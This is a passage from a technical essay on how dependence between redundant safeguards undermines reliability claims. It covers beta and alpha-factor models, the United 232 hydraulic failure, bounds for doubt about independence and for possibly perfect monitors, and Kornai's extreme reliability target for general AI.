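Nuclear plants have kept records of this sort for longer. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, describe the estimates that Idaho National Laboratory makes for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When one of two motor-driven pumps fails to start, the other fails with it in about 1.1% of cases. Each double failure counts as two pump failures, so the equivalent β is about 2%. The share of double failures is 1.5% for design errors, 1.9% for human errors and 3.5% for environmental causes such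 as debris or extreme temperatures.

Common-cause events in the American database fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. This is good for the plants but leaves less data, and Ma and colleagues think analysts may need a new method. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes several rounds of review, with two analysts checking every event, but acknowledges that deciding which failures count as common-cause still depends on engineering judgement.

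### Larger groups of safeguards

The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group of safeguards. In the nuclear records for 1997–2020, all the redundant components failed in only 69 of 405 common-cause events. The assumption causes little error for a pair of safeguards, but for larger groups it can make the estimated probability that all of them fail much too high.

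The alpha-factor model, which American nuclear analysts use, replaces β with a separate fraction for each number of failures. In a group of four, α₂ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly two components fail, and α₃ and α₄ are the fractions for three and four. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* covers this model and several others, including the multiple Greek letter model, in which β is the chance that a failed component shares its failure with at least one other, γ (gamma) is the chance that such a failure reaches a third, and δ (delta) is the chance that it then reaches a fourth.

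With β at 5% and γ and δ both at 50%, a common cause defeats all four modules on 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ of demands. That is a quarter of the floor in the simple model, but still 12,500 times the target. If the shared cause is a power supply, γ and δ are close to 1, and the result is close to the original floor. The finer models therefore need more data to be useful, but large common-cause events are the rarest kind.

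These models matter most for voting systems. If two of three modules must flag a command before the system blocks it, a cause that disables only two is enough to allow a catastrophe. The beta-factor model cannot represent such an event.

### Rules that don't depend on beta

Because nobody can show that β is one in a million, engineers in the most dangerous industries don't rely on the calculation alone. In aviation, the FAA also prohibits designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic. Suppose that three control systems share a pipe, and the manufacturer calculates that the pipe will burst once in ten billion flight hours. That is a tenth of the target rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour, but the design would still break the rule. The manufacturer has to go through the possible failures one at a time and show what would still work after each. This doesn't require a value for β, but it protects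 only against causes that somebody has thought of.

Regulators and standards also limit the reliability anyone may claim for a single system, as British nuclear guidance did for the software at Sizewell B. The IEC checklist similarly limits what can be claimed for a group of safeguards. It sets β to at least 0.5%, so if each module fails once in 100 demands, the claimed joint failure probability cannot fall below 5 × 10⁻⁵, however many modules there are.

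To reach a lower failure probability, the owners need a second group that is unlike the first. Two groups of three modules, each with a joint failure probability of 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, would fail together on 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ of demands if the groups were independent. To stay within 10⁻⁸, no more than about one in 7,000 of a group's failures may have a cause that also disables the other group. That limit is much easier to meet than one in a million, but it is still far below any value in the IEC table.

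Physical separation and diversity are the usual ways to keep two groups from failing together. Separation protects against fires, floods and flying debris, but a shared design error can disable equipment in two buildings as easily as in one. Diversity can protect against the design error, though Hauge and colleagues think it helps more with some equipment than with others. Two methods of measuring the level in a tank may fail under different conditions, for example when the liquid's density changes, whereas using different makes of valve helps less. Technicians who look after many kinds of device may also know each one less well and make more mistakes.

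American nuclear regulators require both redundancy and diversity in digital control systems, mainly because one digital fault could disable several functions. In their 2026 paper, Ma and colleagues recommend that analysts trace these dependencies explicitly instead of representing them with a general factor like β.

### United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, a DC-10 airliner with 296 people on board lost all three hydraulic systems when one engine failed. The pilots needed hydraulic power to move the control surfaces, but any one of the three systems would have supplied enough to fly and land. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), shows how much effort the designers had put into keeping the systems separate.

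Each system had its own fluid and took power from a different engine through two pumps. If an engine stopped, motors could pass power from one system to another without mixing the fluids, and a generator lowered into the airstream could drive an electric pump. The pipes of systems 1 and 3 ran along opposite sides of the fuselage. In the tail, the designers kept system 3's pipes away from the rear to reduce the danger from fragments of the tail engine.

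The designers had foreseen the hazard. In January 1970, the FAA required the DC-10 to have features to minimise the damage from a burst engine rotor. The manufacturer, Douglas, replied that the probability of one engine or system failing in a way that harmed the others was "extremely remote". The FAA accepted this within weeks. Until 1988, it published no guidance on how far fragments might fly.

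About an hour after takeoff, the fan disk of the tail engine burst. Fragments cut the pipes of systems 1 and 3 in the right half of the tailplane. The hydraulic pumps of system 2 were attached to the engine, and the failure tore parts of that system away. The spare pumps and the generator were useless without fluid. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two wing engines and reached Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the failure. The airplane broke up on landing and 111 people died. Another passenger died a month later.

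| What engineers had assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| A disk without defects lasts at least 54,000 flights, so 18,000 is a safe limit | The disk had a defect from its manufacture and burst after 15,503 flights |
| Inspectors would find a crack in time | The disk passed six inspections, the last with a crack about half an inch long |
| Debris from one engine would almost certainly not disable other systems | Debris and the force of the failure disabled all three hydraulic systems |
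| Total hydraulic failure was too unlikely to need a procedure | The crew had to improvise |

In terms of the beta-factor model, the designers had made the independent term extremely small. The risk of losing all three systems therefore depended mainly on how often a disk would burst and hit them all, and adding pumps did not reduce that. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas D-10*, a later review of the accident, notes that the three systems were functionally isolated but ran close together in the cramped tail.

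The six inspections were also not fully independent, because they all used the same method, in which inspectors coat the disk with a fluorescent dye that seeps into cracks. At United's workshop the disk hung from a cable through its central hole, where the crack was, so the cable hid part of the surface unless the inspector turned the disk. The NTSB could not establish why the last inspector missed the crack. It recommended equipment to automate the work and a second check by another person.

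There had been warnings. Industry records for 1976–1983 listed about 200 engine failures in which parts broke out of the casing, and about one in eight caused significant or severe damage to the airplane. In 1971, a Boeing 747 hit a lighting structure on takeoff and landed with only one hydraulic system working. In 1981, a tail-engine failure on a Lockheed L-1011 disabled three of its four hydraulic systems, and it landed using the fourth. In August 1985, a ruptured bulkhead in the tail of a Japan Airlines 747 disabled all four systems, and more than 500 people died.

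These accidents fit the finer models better than the simple one, because a fourth hydraulic system twice kept working when a single cause disabled the other three. Still, the NTSB saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more hydraulic systems of the same kind, and recommended research into backup controls with a different source of power.

The NTSB also found that the damage didn't match the FAA's 1988 guidance, and that the guidance might underestimate how widely large fragments spread. Physical separation always depends on such a forecast. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, describes a similar case at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, where an electrical fault in 2008 released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel at a rate well above the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis.

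Douglas's remedy for the DC-10 was a valve that closes when hydraulic system 3 starts to lose fluid. The valve stops fluid flowing to the tail, which saves enough hydraulic power for limited control. The FAA required it. The NTSB thought the valve would work if a tail engine burst again, but noted that it added no protection against a failure of either wing engine. Board member Jim Burnett dissented from the NTSB's finding on the cause of the crash, which centred on United's inspections. Burnett argued that a burst disk was foreseeable, even if remote, and that Douglas and the FAA had no right to dismiss it when they could have taken reasonable precautions. As evidence, Burnett cited how readily Douglas had corrected the design after the crash.

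## Whether pessimism about each safeguard can make up for dependence between them

Engineers who know that two safeguards may fail together sometimes multiply the failure probabilities anyway, using deliberately high figures in the hope that the pessimism will cover any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo heard this argument from engineers who were licensing a protection system with two software-based safeguards, A and B, either of which could act alone. The system was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a million. The engineers claimed failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ for A and 10⁻² for B, which multiply to exactly 10⁻⁶.

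Pessimism about each safeguard can make up for dependence between them only if both claimed failure probabilities are well above the true ones, the dependence is modest, and the margin in the claims is larger than the effect of the dependence. The engineers believed that their claims were very conservative. They also expected a thorough analysis of how the two designs differed, which might show that any dependence was modest. But they did not compare the size of the margin with that of the dependence.

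Suppose the claimed failure rates for A and B are both ten times too high, so that A really fails on 10⁻⁵ of demands and B on 10⁻³. If they were independent, they would fail together on 10⁻⁸ of demands, and the claim of 10⁻⁶ for the system would be 100 times too high. The system claim therefore holds as long as dependence makes joint failures no more than 100 times as common. But if B fails on every demand that A fails on, joint failures are 1,000 times as common, and the system fails on 10⁻⁵ of demands, ten times the claim.

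In the Knight–Leveson experiment, pairs of programs failed together on average 36 times as often as independence predicts. To make up for this through pessimism alone, an engineer would have to overstate each program's failure probability sixfold. The required factor grows with the number of safeguards, to about 19 for each program in a group of three and about 36 in a group of four.

Littlewood and Povyakalo object that the argument uses pessimism about how often each safeguard fails to make up for optimism about whether the safeguards fail independently. Tests may show that safeguard A fails much less often than the engineers claim, but not whether safeguard B fails on the same demands. Littlewood and Povyakalo also want the engineers to say how confident they are that the pessimism is enough to offset the optimism.

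Measuring the dependence between safeguards and correcting for it is risky. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, shows that a reliability figure based on a fitted model of dependence can miss the true value entirely, and that collecting more data doesn't fix this. The paper reports associations between 0.58 and 0.92, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means always failing together. At 0.58, two safeguards that each fail on 1% of demands would fail together on about 0.58% of them, or 58 times as often as if they were independent.

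### Putting a number on the doubt

Two safeguards are "not worse than independent" if the probability that both fail is no greater than the product of their separate failure probabilities. Littlewood and Povyakalo's solution is to have the assessor also state a doubt d, the probability that this condition is false.

Let p_A and p_B be the two failure probabilities, with A the better safeguard. If the condition is true, both fail on at most p_A × p_B of demands. If it is false, they still can't fail together more often than A fails alone. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an upper bound on the assessor's average:

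(1 − d) × p_A × p_B + d × p_A.

With a doubt of 10%, the licensing example gives

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁵,

which is about eleven times the engineers' claim. The doubt accounts for more than nine-tenths of it.

Lowering B's figure from 10⁻² to 10⁻³ would reduce this bound only from 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering A's figure tenfold would reduce the bound tenfold, because A's figure limits the probability that both safeguards fail if they turn out to be dependent.

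The same reasoning works for more than two safeguards. Four checking modules with a bound of 0.01 each meet the target of 10⁻⁸ only if the doubt d is zero. A fifth module lowers the product to 10⁻¹⁰, but the doubt still adds d × 0.01, so d has to be below about one in a million. This is about as hard to show as the value of β that the same modules needed in the beta-factor model.

### Testing the safeguards together

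The bound falls if the whole system handles many demands without failing. Littlewood and Povyakalo apply the worst-case method that Bishop and colleagues used for a single safeguard. They assign probability 1 − d to the system's failure probability being p_A × p_B, and probability d to whichever higher value gives the highest average failure probability after the clean record. For two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands, with a doubt d of 10%, the bound starts at about 10⁻⁴. After 2,000 clean demands, it is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ and the doubt has fallen to 3.7%.

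No number of tests can support the original licensing claim in this way, because the worst-case average always stays above the product of the two claims, which is already 10⁻⁶. Littlewood and Povyakalo therefore consider claims with a product of 10⁻⁷. Their method gives the following numbers of clean demands needed to support a system failure probability of 10⁻⁶.

| Doubt | A at 10⁻⁴, B at 10⁻³ | A at 10⁻⁴·⁵, B at 10⁻²·⁵ | A at 10⁻⁵, B at 10⁻² |
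|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43,667 | 43,667 | 10,642 |
| 5% | about 21,100 | about 18,500 | 0 |
| 1% | 1,055 | 0 | 0 |

By the rule of three, testing the whole system directly would take about three million demands without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure probability is at most 10⁻⁶. This is far more than the largest figure in the table. Littlewood and Povyakalo say that 43,667 tests would have been about ten times too many for the Sizewell B software, but that assessors of a later British reactor design might run 50,000.

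The table also shows that unequal safeguards need fewer tests, even when the product of their failure probabilities is the same. If the doubt is justified, the system may be only as reliable as A, so it helps if A is close to the target. In the last column, A's failure probability is within a factor of ten of 10⁻⁶, so a doubt of 5% adds only 5 × 10⁻⁷.

But somebody then has to show that A fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 clean tests of A alone. People usually use two safeguards to avoid needing one that good. The advantage also disappears in a long test. After 100,000 clean demands, the claim of 10⁻⁶ can tolerate a doubt of about 21% for every pair of claims with a product of 10⁻⁷ that Littlewood and Povyakalo tried.

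More pessimism in the claims helps little here too. If the claims for A and B are both 10⁻⁴, their product is 100 times below the target instead of ten, but the tolerable doubt after 100,000 clean demands rises only from 21% to 23%.

### What the two safeguards did during the test

These calculations treat p_A and p_B as known and use only whether the whole system failed, not what each safeguard did. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, warns that this can make the results too optimistic.

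Popov recalls an earlier finding about assessors who treat conservative upper bounds for the two safeguards as exact. If neither safeguard fails in the tests, a model that uses the separate results becomes more pessimistic about the system, while a model that looks only at the system becomes more optimistic. The reason is that neither safeguard fails on a given demand with probability

1 − p_A − p_B + p_AB,

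where p_AB is the probability that both fail. With p_A and p_B fixed, this is highest when the failures coincide, because they are then spread over fewer demands.

A record without failures can greatly increase doubt about independence. Suppose safeguard A has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand and B has one of 10⁻³, and neither fails in 43,667 demands. This record is about 79 times as likely if B fails whenever A does as it is if they fail independently. An assessor who initially gave independence a 90% probability and this form of dependence 10% would now give dependence about 90%.

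That conclusion would be absurd, since B should have failed about 44 times and never did. The sensible explanation is that the claims were too high. To conclude this, the assessor has to treat p_A and p_B as uncertain and update them from the tests as well, which means stating more beliefs at the start. Littlewood and Povyakalo acknowledged that their model does not update beliefs about the separate safeguards, and planned to extend it. They expected that if the safeguards sometimes failed one at a time but never together, this would be good evidence against dependence.

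### Where the doubt could come from

An assessor also needs a reason for choosing 10% rather than 1% or 30%. Littlewood and Povyakalo found that safety engineers and regulators were willing to say "I am 90% confident that failures of these channels will be independent", or something similar, and to defend this with their knowledge of the design. But these statements are about exact independence, and Littlewood and Povyakalo do not know whether the same experts could defend 90% confidence in "not worse than independent".

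There is little evidence to check such a figure against. In data from the Knight–Leveson experiment, a statistical test failed to reject "not worse than independent" for 139 of 162 pairs of programs. Littlewood and Povyakalo use the share of the other 23 pairs, 14%, as an estimate of the doubt. This may well be too low, because several of the programs never failed, and a pair that includes one of them would pass the test whatever faults it had. The programs were also student work on a small problem, not safety software.

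Operators could collect better evidence by recording each time one safeguard fails and the other saves the system. Littlewood and Povyakalo know of no real system where this is done routinely. They suggest that an industry with a good record could instead calculate how much doubt each of its past approvals could have tolerated, and use the smallest of these values for the next system. The next approval would then be at least as strict as earlier ones, though this doesn't show that the earlier ones were strict enough.

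Littlewood and Povyakalo think the most plausible use of their method is to challenge other people's claims. A regulator can take an applicant's figures for the two safeguards and the number of failure-free tests, and calculate the largest doubt the claim allows. With figures of 10⁻⁴ for A and 10⁻³ for B, and 10,000 failure-free tests, a claim of 10⁻⁶ requires a doubt of no more than 2.4%. The applicant must then justify that level of confidence.

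### A safeguard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this doubt by pairing a complex safeguard A with a safeguard B so simple that it may be perfect. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and let q be the probability that B is imperfect. As explained earlier, if both values are known, the probability that the system fails on a random demand is at most p_A × q, even if an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Although a hard demand can make both safeguards more likely to fail, it can't make B more likely to contain a fault.

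Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain this with two urns. The balls in the first urn represent all possible demands, and the black ones are those on which A fails. The balls in the second represent all the programs that similar teams might have written for B using the same methods, and the black ones are the imperfect programs. One ball is drawn independently from each urn, and the system can fail only if both are black. This also gives q a meaning, as the proportion of black balls in the second urn, although nobody can observe that proportion directly.

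Littlewood and Rushby suggest that q could be between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ for a suitable safeguard. They suggest a probability of 10⁻⁵ for a mistake common to both safeguards, which is the lowest figure that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common causes. With p_A at 10⁻³ and q at 10⁻², as in the earlier example, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

The same method applies when B is a monitor that checks A's work and raises an alarm. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is then at most A's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus the rate of failures from anything A and the monitor share. Littlewood and Rushby think 10⁻³ is a plausible probability of imperfection for a simple monitor.

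In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfers was issuing the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system was designed, probably to avoid false alarms, to ignore that computer's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

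### Learning whether a safeguard is perfect

Popov questions the assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, which implies that B is either perfect or no better than A. That is hard to believe of a real safeguard. The assumption is safe for calculating a bound before any tests, but it can seriously mislead assessors when they learn from tests. Suppose A fails on a test demand and B handles it correctly. Under the assumption, an imperfect B would have failed too, so the assessors must conclude that B is certainly perfect, and so is the whole system.

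A failure of B shows that B is not perfect, so the argument from perfection no longer holds. A log that records only system failures may not show the failure. An assessor who has stated little beyond a belief in perfection may then be unable to regain confidence, however much failure-free operation follows, as Salako and Muhammad found for single safeguards.

Even if B has never failed, it is hard to become more confident that it is perfect. Zhao and colleagues point out that a long record without failures fits a perfect program and one with a tiny failure probability equally well. In the worst case, even infinitely many tests without a failure do not make the assessor more confident that B is perfect.

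They therefore count B as "quasi-perfect" if its failure probability is no higher than some very small figure ε. For a reactor that expects 100 demands on its safeguards over 50 years, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives about a 99% chance that B never fails in that time. If q now means the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

ε × (1 − q) + p_A × q.

The system's bound can no longer fall below ε, but tests can now lower the upper bound on q. In one example, A has a bound of 10⁻⁴, ε is 10⁻⁶, and at least 90% of the programs that B's developers might have produced are perfect. The upper bound on q is then 10% after one clean test, 4.7% after 1,000 and 2.5% after 100,000. Between the first test and the 100,000th, the bound on the system's failure probability falls from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, with at least 85% confidence. If only 22% of the possible programs are perfect, the bound on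 q is 78% after one test and still 74% after 100,000. For any realistic amount of testing, the result depends mostly on what the assessor believes about the development method.

### When both probabilities are uncertain

An assessor is usually unsure of both p_A and q, and the two beliefs may be connected. For example, both values may be high if the developers misunderstood what the plant needs. Multiplying the assessor's average values for p_A and q would then understate the risk.

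Littlewood and Rushby account for all such connections in their probability of a common mistake. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, instead look for bounds that hold however the two beliefs are connected. The simplest method multiplies the two claimed bounds and adds the doubts about them. If the assessor is 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% sure that q is below 10⁻², they can be at least 90% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁷.

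The assessor's average can be much worse. It is about 0.05 in the worst case, where the two 5% doubts coincide and p_A and q are then both 1. It falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶ if the assessor can also rule out values of p_A above 10⁻³ and values of q above 0.1. Engineers had told Littlewood and Povyakalo that they could often rule out such extremes, but the argument now depends mostly on their being certain of this.

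Another of their results shows exactly how much pessimism is enough. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of p_A × q is at most

√(average of p_A² × average of q²),

however the beliefs are connected. This in turn is no more than the product obtained by raising each average by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the assessor's beliefs are spread. An assessor who makes both figures pessimistic by this amount can safely multiply them.

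In one example, the averages are 0.000476 for p_A and 0.00474 for q, and their product is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. Adding one standard deviation to each average gives a safe figure of 7.4 × 10⁻⁶, and using the inequality directly gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. The pessimism raises the figure by only a factor of two or three because the beliefs are fairly narrow. If each standard deviation were four times the average, the safe figure would be 25 times the simple product.

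This nearly justifies the engineers' original argument, but only when one of the safeguards may be perfect. It covers dependence between an assessor's beliefs about the safeguards, but two safeguards that both have faults can still fail together on hard demands, even if the assessor knows both failure probabilities exactly.

One of the bounds in this paper is too low. If the assessor holds the two 95% beliefs above, and the averages of p_A and q are no higher than 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², Littlewood and Povyakalo give an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the average of the product. But the assessor could give a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁶ to the case where p_A and q are both 1, and put the rest of each 5% doubt on values just above the two limits. This fits every stated belief, yet the average of the product is at least 9 × 10⁻⁶. For similar beliefs, Zhao and colleagues later gave a much looser bound of about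 3 × 10⁻⁴. A simpler argument gives a bound of 10⁻⁵, because the system can't fail more often than A does.

### Pairing software with hardware

Some protection systems pair a software-based safeguard with a hardware-only one, and engineers usually know much more about how the hardware fails. *A conservative bound for the probability of failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2014) draws on a reactor study in which engineers had sorted the demands into fewer than 20 classes according to the equipment each required, and had estimated the hardware's failure probability for every class. For the software, they had only an average over all demands.

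According to Bishop and colleagues, the software's failures would do the most harm in the classes where the hardware-only safeguard is weakest. The analyst therefore assumes that the software-based safeguard always fails in the worst class, then in the next worst, and so on until these failures account for the software's average failure probability. That average is 0.001 in their example, which uses invented figures.

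| Share of demands | Hardware-only safeguard fails | Hardware in the other safeguard fails | Software fails, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.994 |
| 0.00009 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 0.0009 | 0.007 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 |
| 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.09 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0 |

In each row, the analyst adds the last two columns, multiplies the sum by the hardware-only safeguard's failure probability, and weights the result by the share of demands. The total is 7.3 × 10⁻⁶. If the software failed equally often in every class, the total would be 6.8 × 10⁻⁷, so ignoring the differences could understate the risk by a factor of almost eleven. Without any information about the classes, the bound would be the better safeguard's failure probability, 4.7 × 10⁻⁴.

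To make up for the dependence in this case, an engineer using a single software figure for every class would have to raise it from 0.001 to about 0.015. The factor needed depends on how much the hardware-only safeguard's failure probability varies between classes. It can never exceed that safeguard's failure probability in its worst class divided by its average failure probability, a ratio of about 19 in the example.

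The calculation requires that the hardware-only safeguard is equally likely to fail on every demand within a class, and that one safeguard's failure can't cause the other to fail. Shared stresses, such as an earthquake, need their own classes with higher failure probabilities. If the hardware contains complicated logic, it may have design faults that affect only some demands in a class. In that case, Bishop and colleagues recommend treating it like a second piece of software, which requires a more conservative method.

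## When the argument behind the bound may be wrong

An assessor who has allowed for dependence between safeguards still has to trust the argument behind the figures. Someone may have tested the modules on the wrong commands, left a hazard out of the model or misplaced a decimal point. To allow for such mistakes, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the risk of a catastrophe into two parts. Let X be the catastrophe and A the condition that the safety argument is sound. Then

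P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. A safety report normally gives only P(X | A).

Suppose engineers calculate a risk of 10⁻⁹, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious flaw. The total risk then also depends on how dangerous the system is if the argument is flawed.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
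|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

If nobody can bound the risk when the argument is flawed, the total risk could be as high as one in 1,000, and refining the calculation from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would not change that.

The earlier doubt about independence is an example of this. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument for the four checking modules' independence is wrong, this could add as much as 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ to the risk, a thousand times the target. That calculation assumes each module's bound of 0.01 still holds, which may not be true if the mistake is in the tests.

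Using pessimistic inputs doesn't solve this problem. Ord and colleagues point out that an analyst can choose the most extreme values compatible with the data and still have the wrong theory, the wrong model or an arithmetic error.

### How often arguments are wrong

Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

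For safeguards, the theory is ordinary probability and the calculation is often a short multiplication, so most of the doubt is about the model's assumptions that the tests were representative, the failures independent and the list of hazards complete. But calculations in this field are sometimes wrong too. One of Littlewood and Povyakalo's bounds, described above, was too low by a factor of more than four.

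There are no good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues look at other fields. Journals had retracted about six in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. One statistical model estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues think it is reasonable to guess that risk assessors make one mistake in 1,000 simple calculations.

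These figures are only loosely relevant, because a rounding error seldom overturns a conclusion and a safety case usually gets more checking than a drug chart. They still make it hard to believe that any long argument has only a one-in-a-billion chance of a serious flaw.

### The colliders again

According to Ord and colleagues, the supernova argument for the Brookhaven collider, which bounds the risk at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. The risk if the argument is wrong would have to be below about 7 × 10⁻⁷ a year for the possible error to add less to the total risk than the bound does.

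In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw that physicists had missed. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if it had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe that. Their corrected bound was 10⁻¹² a year, which is lower than the original. So experts can overlook a flaw in an important safety argument for years, but finding one doesn't mean the risk was high.

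For the newer Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues start from an acceptable loss. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the possibility of a flawed safety argument may add at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to the risk. Even if the argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster if it is flawed must be below 0.15%. They think such a low figure needs its own argument, and that the existing safety report should not be treated as final.

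Doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate of 50% as easily as raise it, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. They also accept that their own paper may be wrong, but even someone who thinks there is a 90% chance of that should revise 10⁻⁹ to 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷.

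The pencil example shows how much the result depends on P(X | not A). The formula doesn't supply this number, and people who disagree about a collider's risk will probably disagree about it too. Engineers can often estimate it better, because they may have a bound that still holds when the argument is wrong, such as the failure probability of a single module.

### One failure in 10⁶⁴ operations

Kornai asks how reliable an artificial general intelligence would have to be to threaten humanity no more than nature does. Designers of radioactive equipment try to keep its emissions well below natural background radiation, and Kornai applies the same idea to extinction. There have been five great mass extinctions in the past half billion years, or about one every 10⁸ years.

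Kornai next counts the machine's opportunities to do harm. Future clock speeds have no obvious limit, so Kornai uses physics to cap each processor at 10⁵⁶ logic operations a year. In the 10⁸ years between two natural mass extinctions, the machine would perform 10⁸ × 10⁵⁶ = 10⁶⁴ operations. Any of them might push "the wrong button", so the machine may fail no more than once in 10⁶⁴ operations, or once in 10⁶⁷ with a safety margin of 1,000.

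The figure of 10⁵⁶ operations a year seems to be a mistake. Kornai takes the limit to be one operation per Planck time, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. That allows about 6 × 10⁵⁰ operations a year, so 10⁵⁶ is about 170,000 times too high. The corrected requirement is about one failure in 6 × 10⁵⁸ operations, which is equally unattainable.

Physicists can measure the best-known quantities to about 12 significant digits, and industry controls some processes to nine. Kornai concludes that no physical safety device could meet the requirement, only a mathematical proof. Kornai proposes formalizing the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who acts for a purpose must, to be consistent, respect the freedom and well-being of others who do.

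The product rule, though, implies that sixteen independent modules that each fail once in 10,000 operations would be enough, since (10⁻⁴)¹⁶ = 10⁻⁶⁴. Nobody could have good reason to believe that result. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the modules are not independent. In the worst case they fail together once in 10,000 operations, which contributes 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹⁰ to the bound. Three modules already bring the total to within about 1% of that figure, so the other thirteen barely lower it. To reach 10⁻⁶⁴, the owners would need to know that the chance of dependence was below 10⁻⁶⁰.

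Readers of an online forum raised a related problem when they discussed an earlier version of Kornai's paper, which set the limit at 10⁻⁶³. One compared the machine to a computer chip. A tree that falls on a laptop destroys every transistor at once. Chips work because most transistor failures happen together in accidents like this. If transistors failed independently at the same average rate, failures would be far too common for a chip to work.

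The same applies to a machine with a dangerous design. The flaw belongs to the whole machine, so spreading the risk evenly over 10⁵⁶ operations makes little sense. Without dividing the risk this way, the requirement is a risk of at most 10⁻⁸ a year. For a machine that runs continuously, this is about 900 times stricter than aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ an hour for one failure condition, which is severe but still a target engineers can discuss.

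Another reader said their confidence in different beliefs never varied by 63 orders of magnitude, and that if it did, they would know they were overconfident. Kornai argues in the paper that degrees of belief are irrelevant to a theorem, because even a superior intelligence cannot make a proven theorem false. But people can still be wrong about whether a supposed proof is correct.

### Proofs too long to read

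Kornai's paper gives three examples of mistakes that survived in mathematics or physics for between one and eleven years. Dividing three by the number of published papers, which is at most three million, gives an error rate of at least one in a million. This lower limit is very weak because it counts only three mistakes. The retraction figures suggest a rate at least a thousand times higher.

Kornai therefore wanted safety to depend only on proofs short enough for people to check. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, was scattered over 20,000 pages, and only a couple of hundred people could judge it. Kornai doubted that many mathematicians would bet their lives on that proof for $100. The proof of Sylow's first theorem takes only 350 lines in a form a computer can check, and most people who know it would readily take the same bet.

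Computer checking has since made the length of a proof much less important. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's AI model Claude. The proof has 17 million lines, 100 times as many as the longest computer-checked proof that Kornai described. It is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that no human understands the proof yet.

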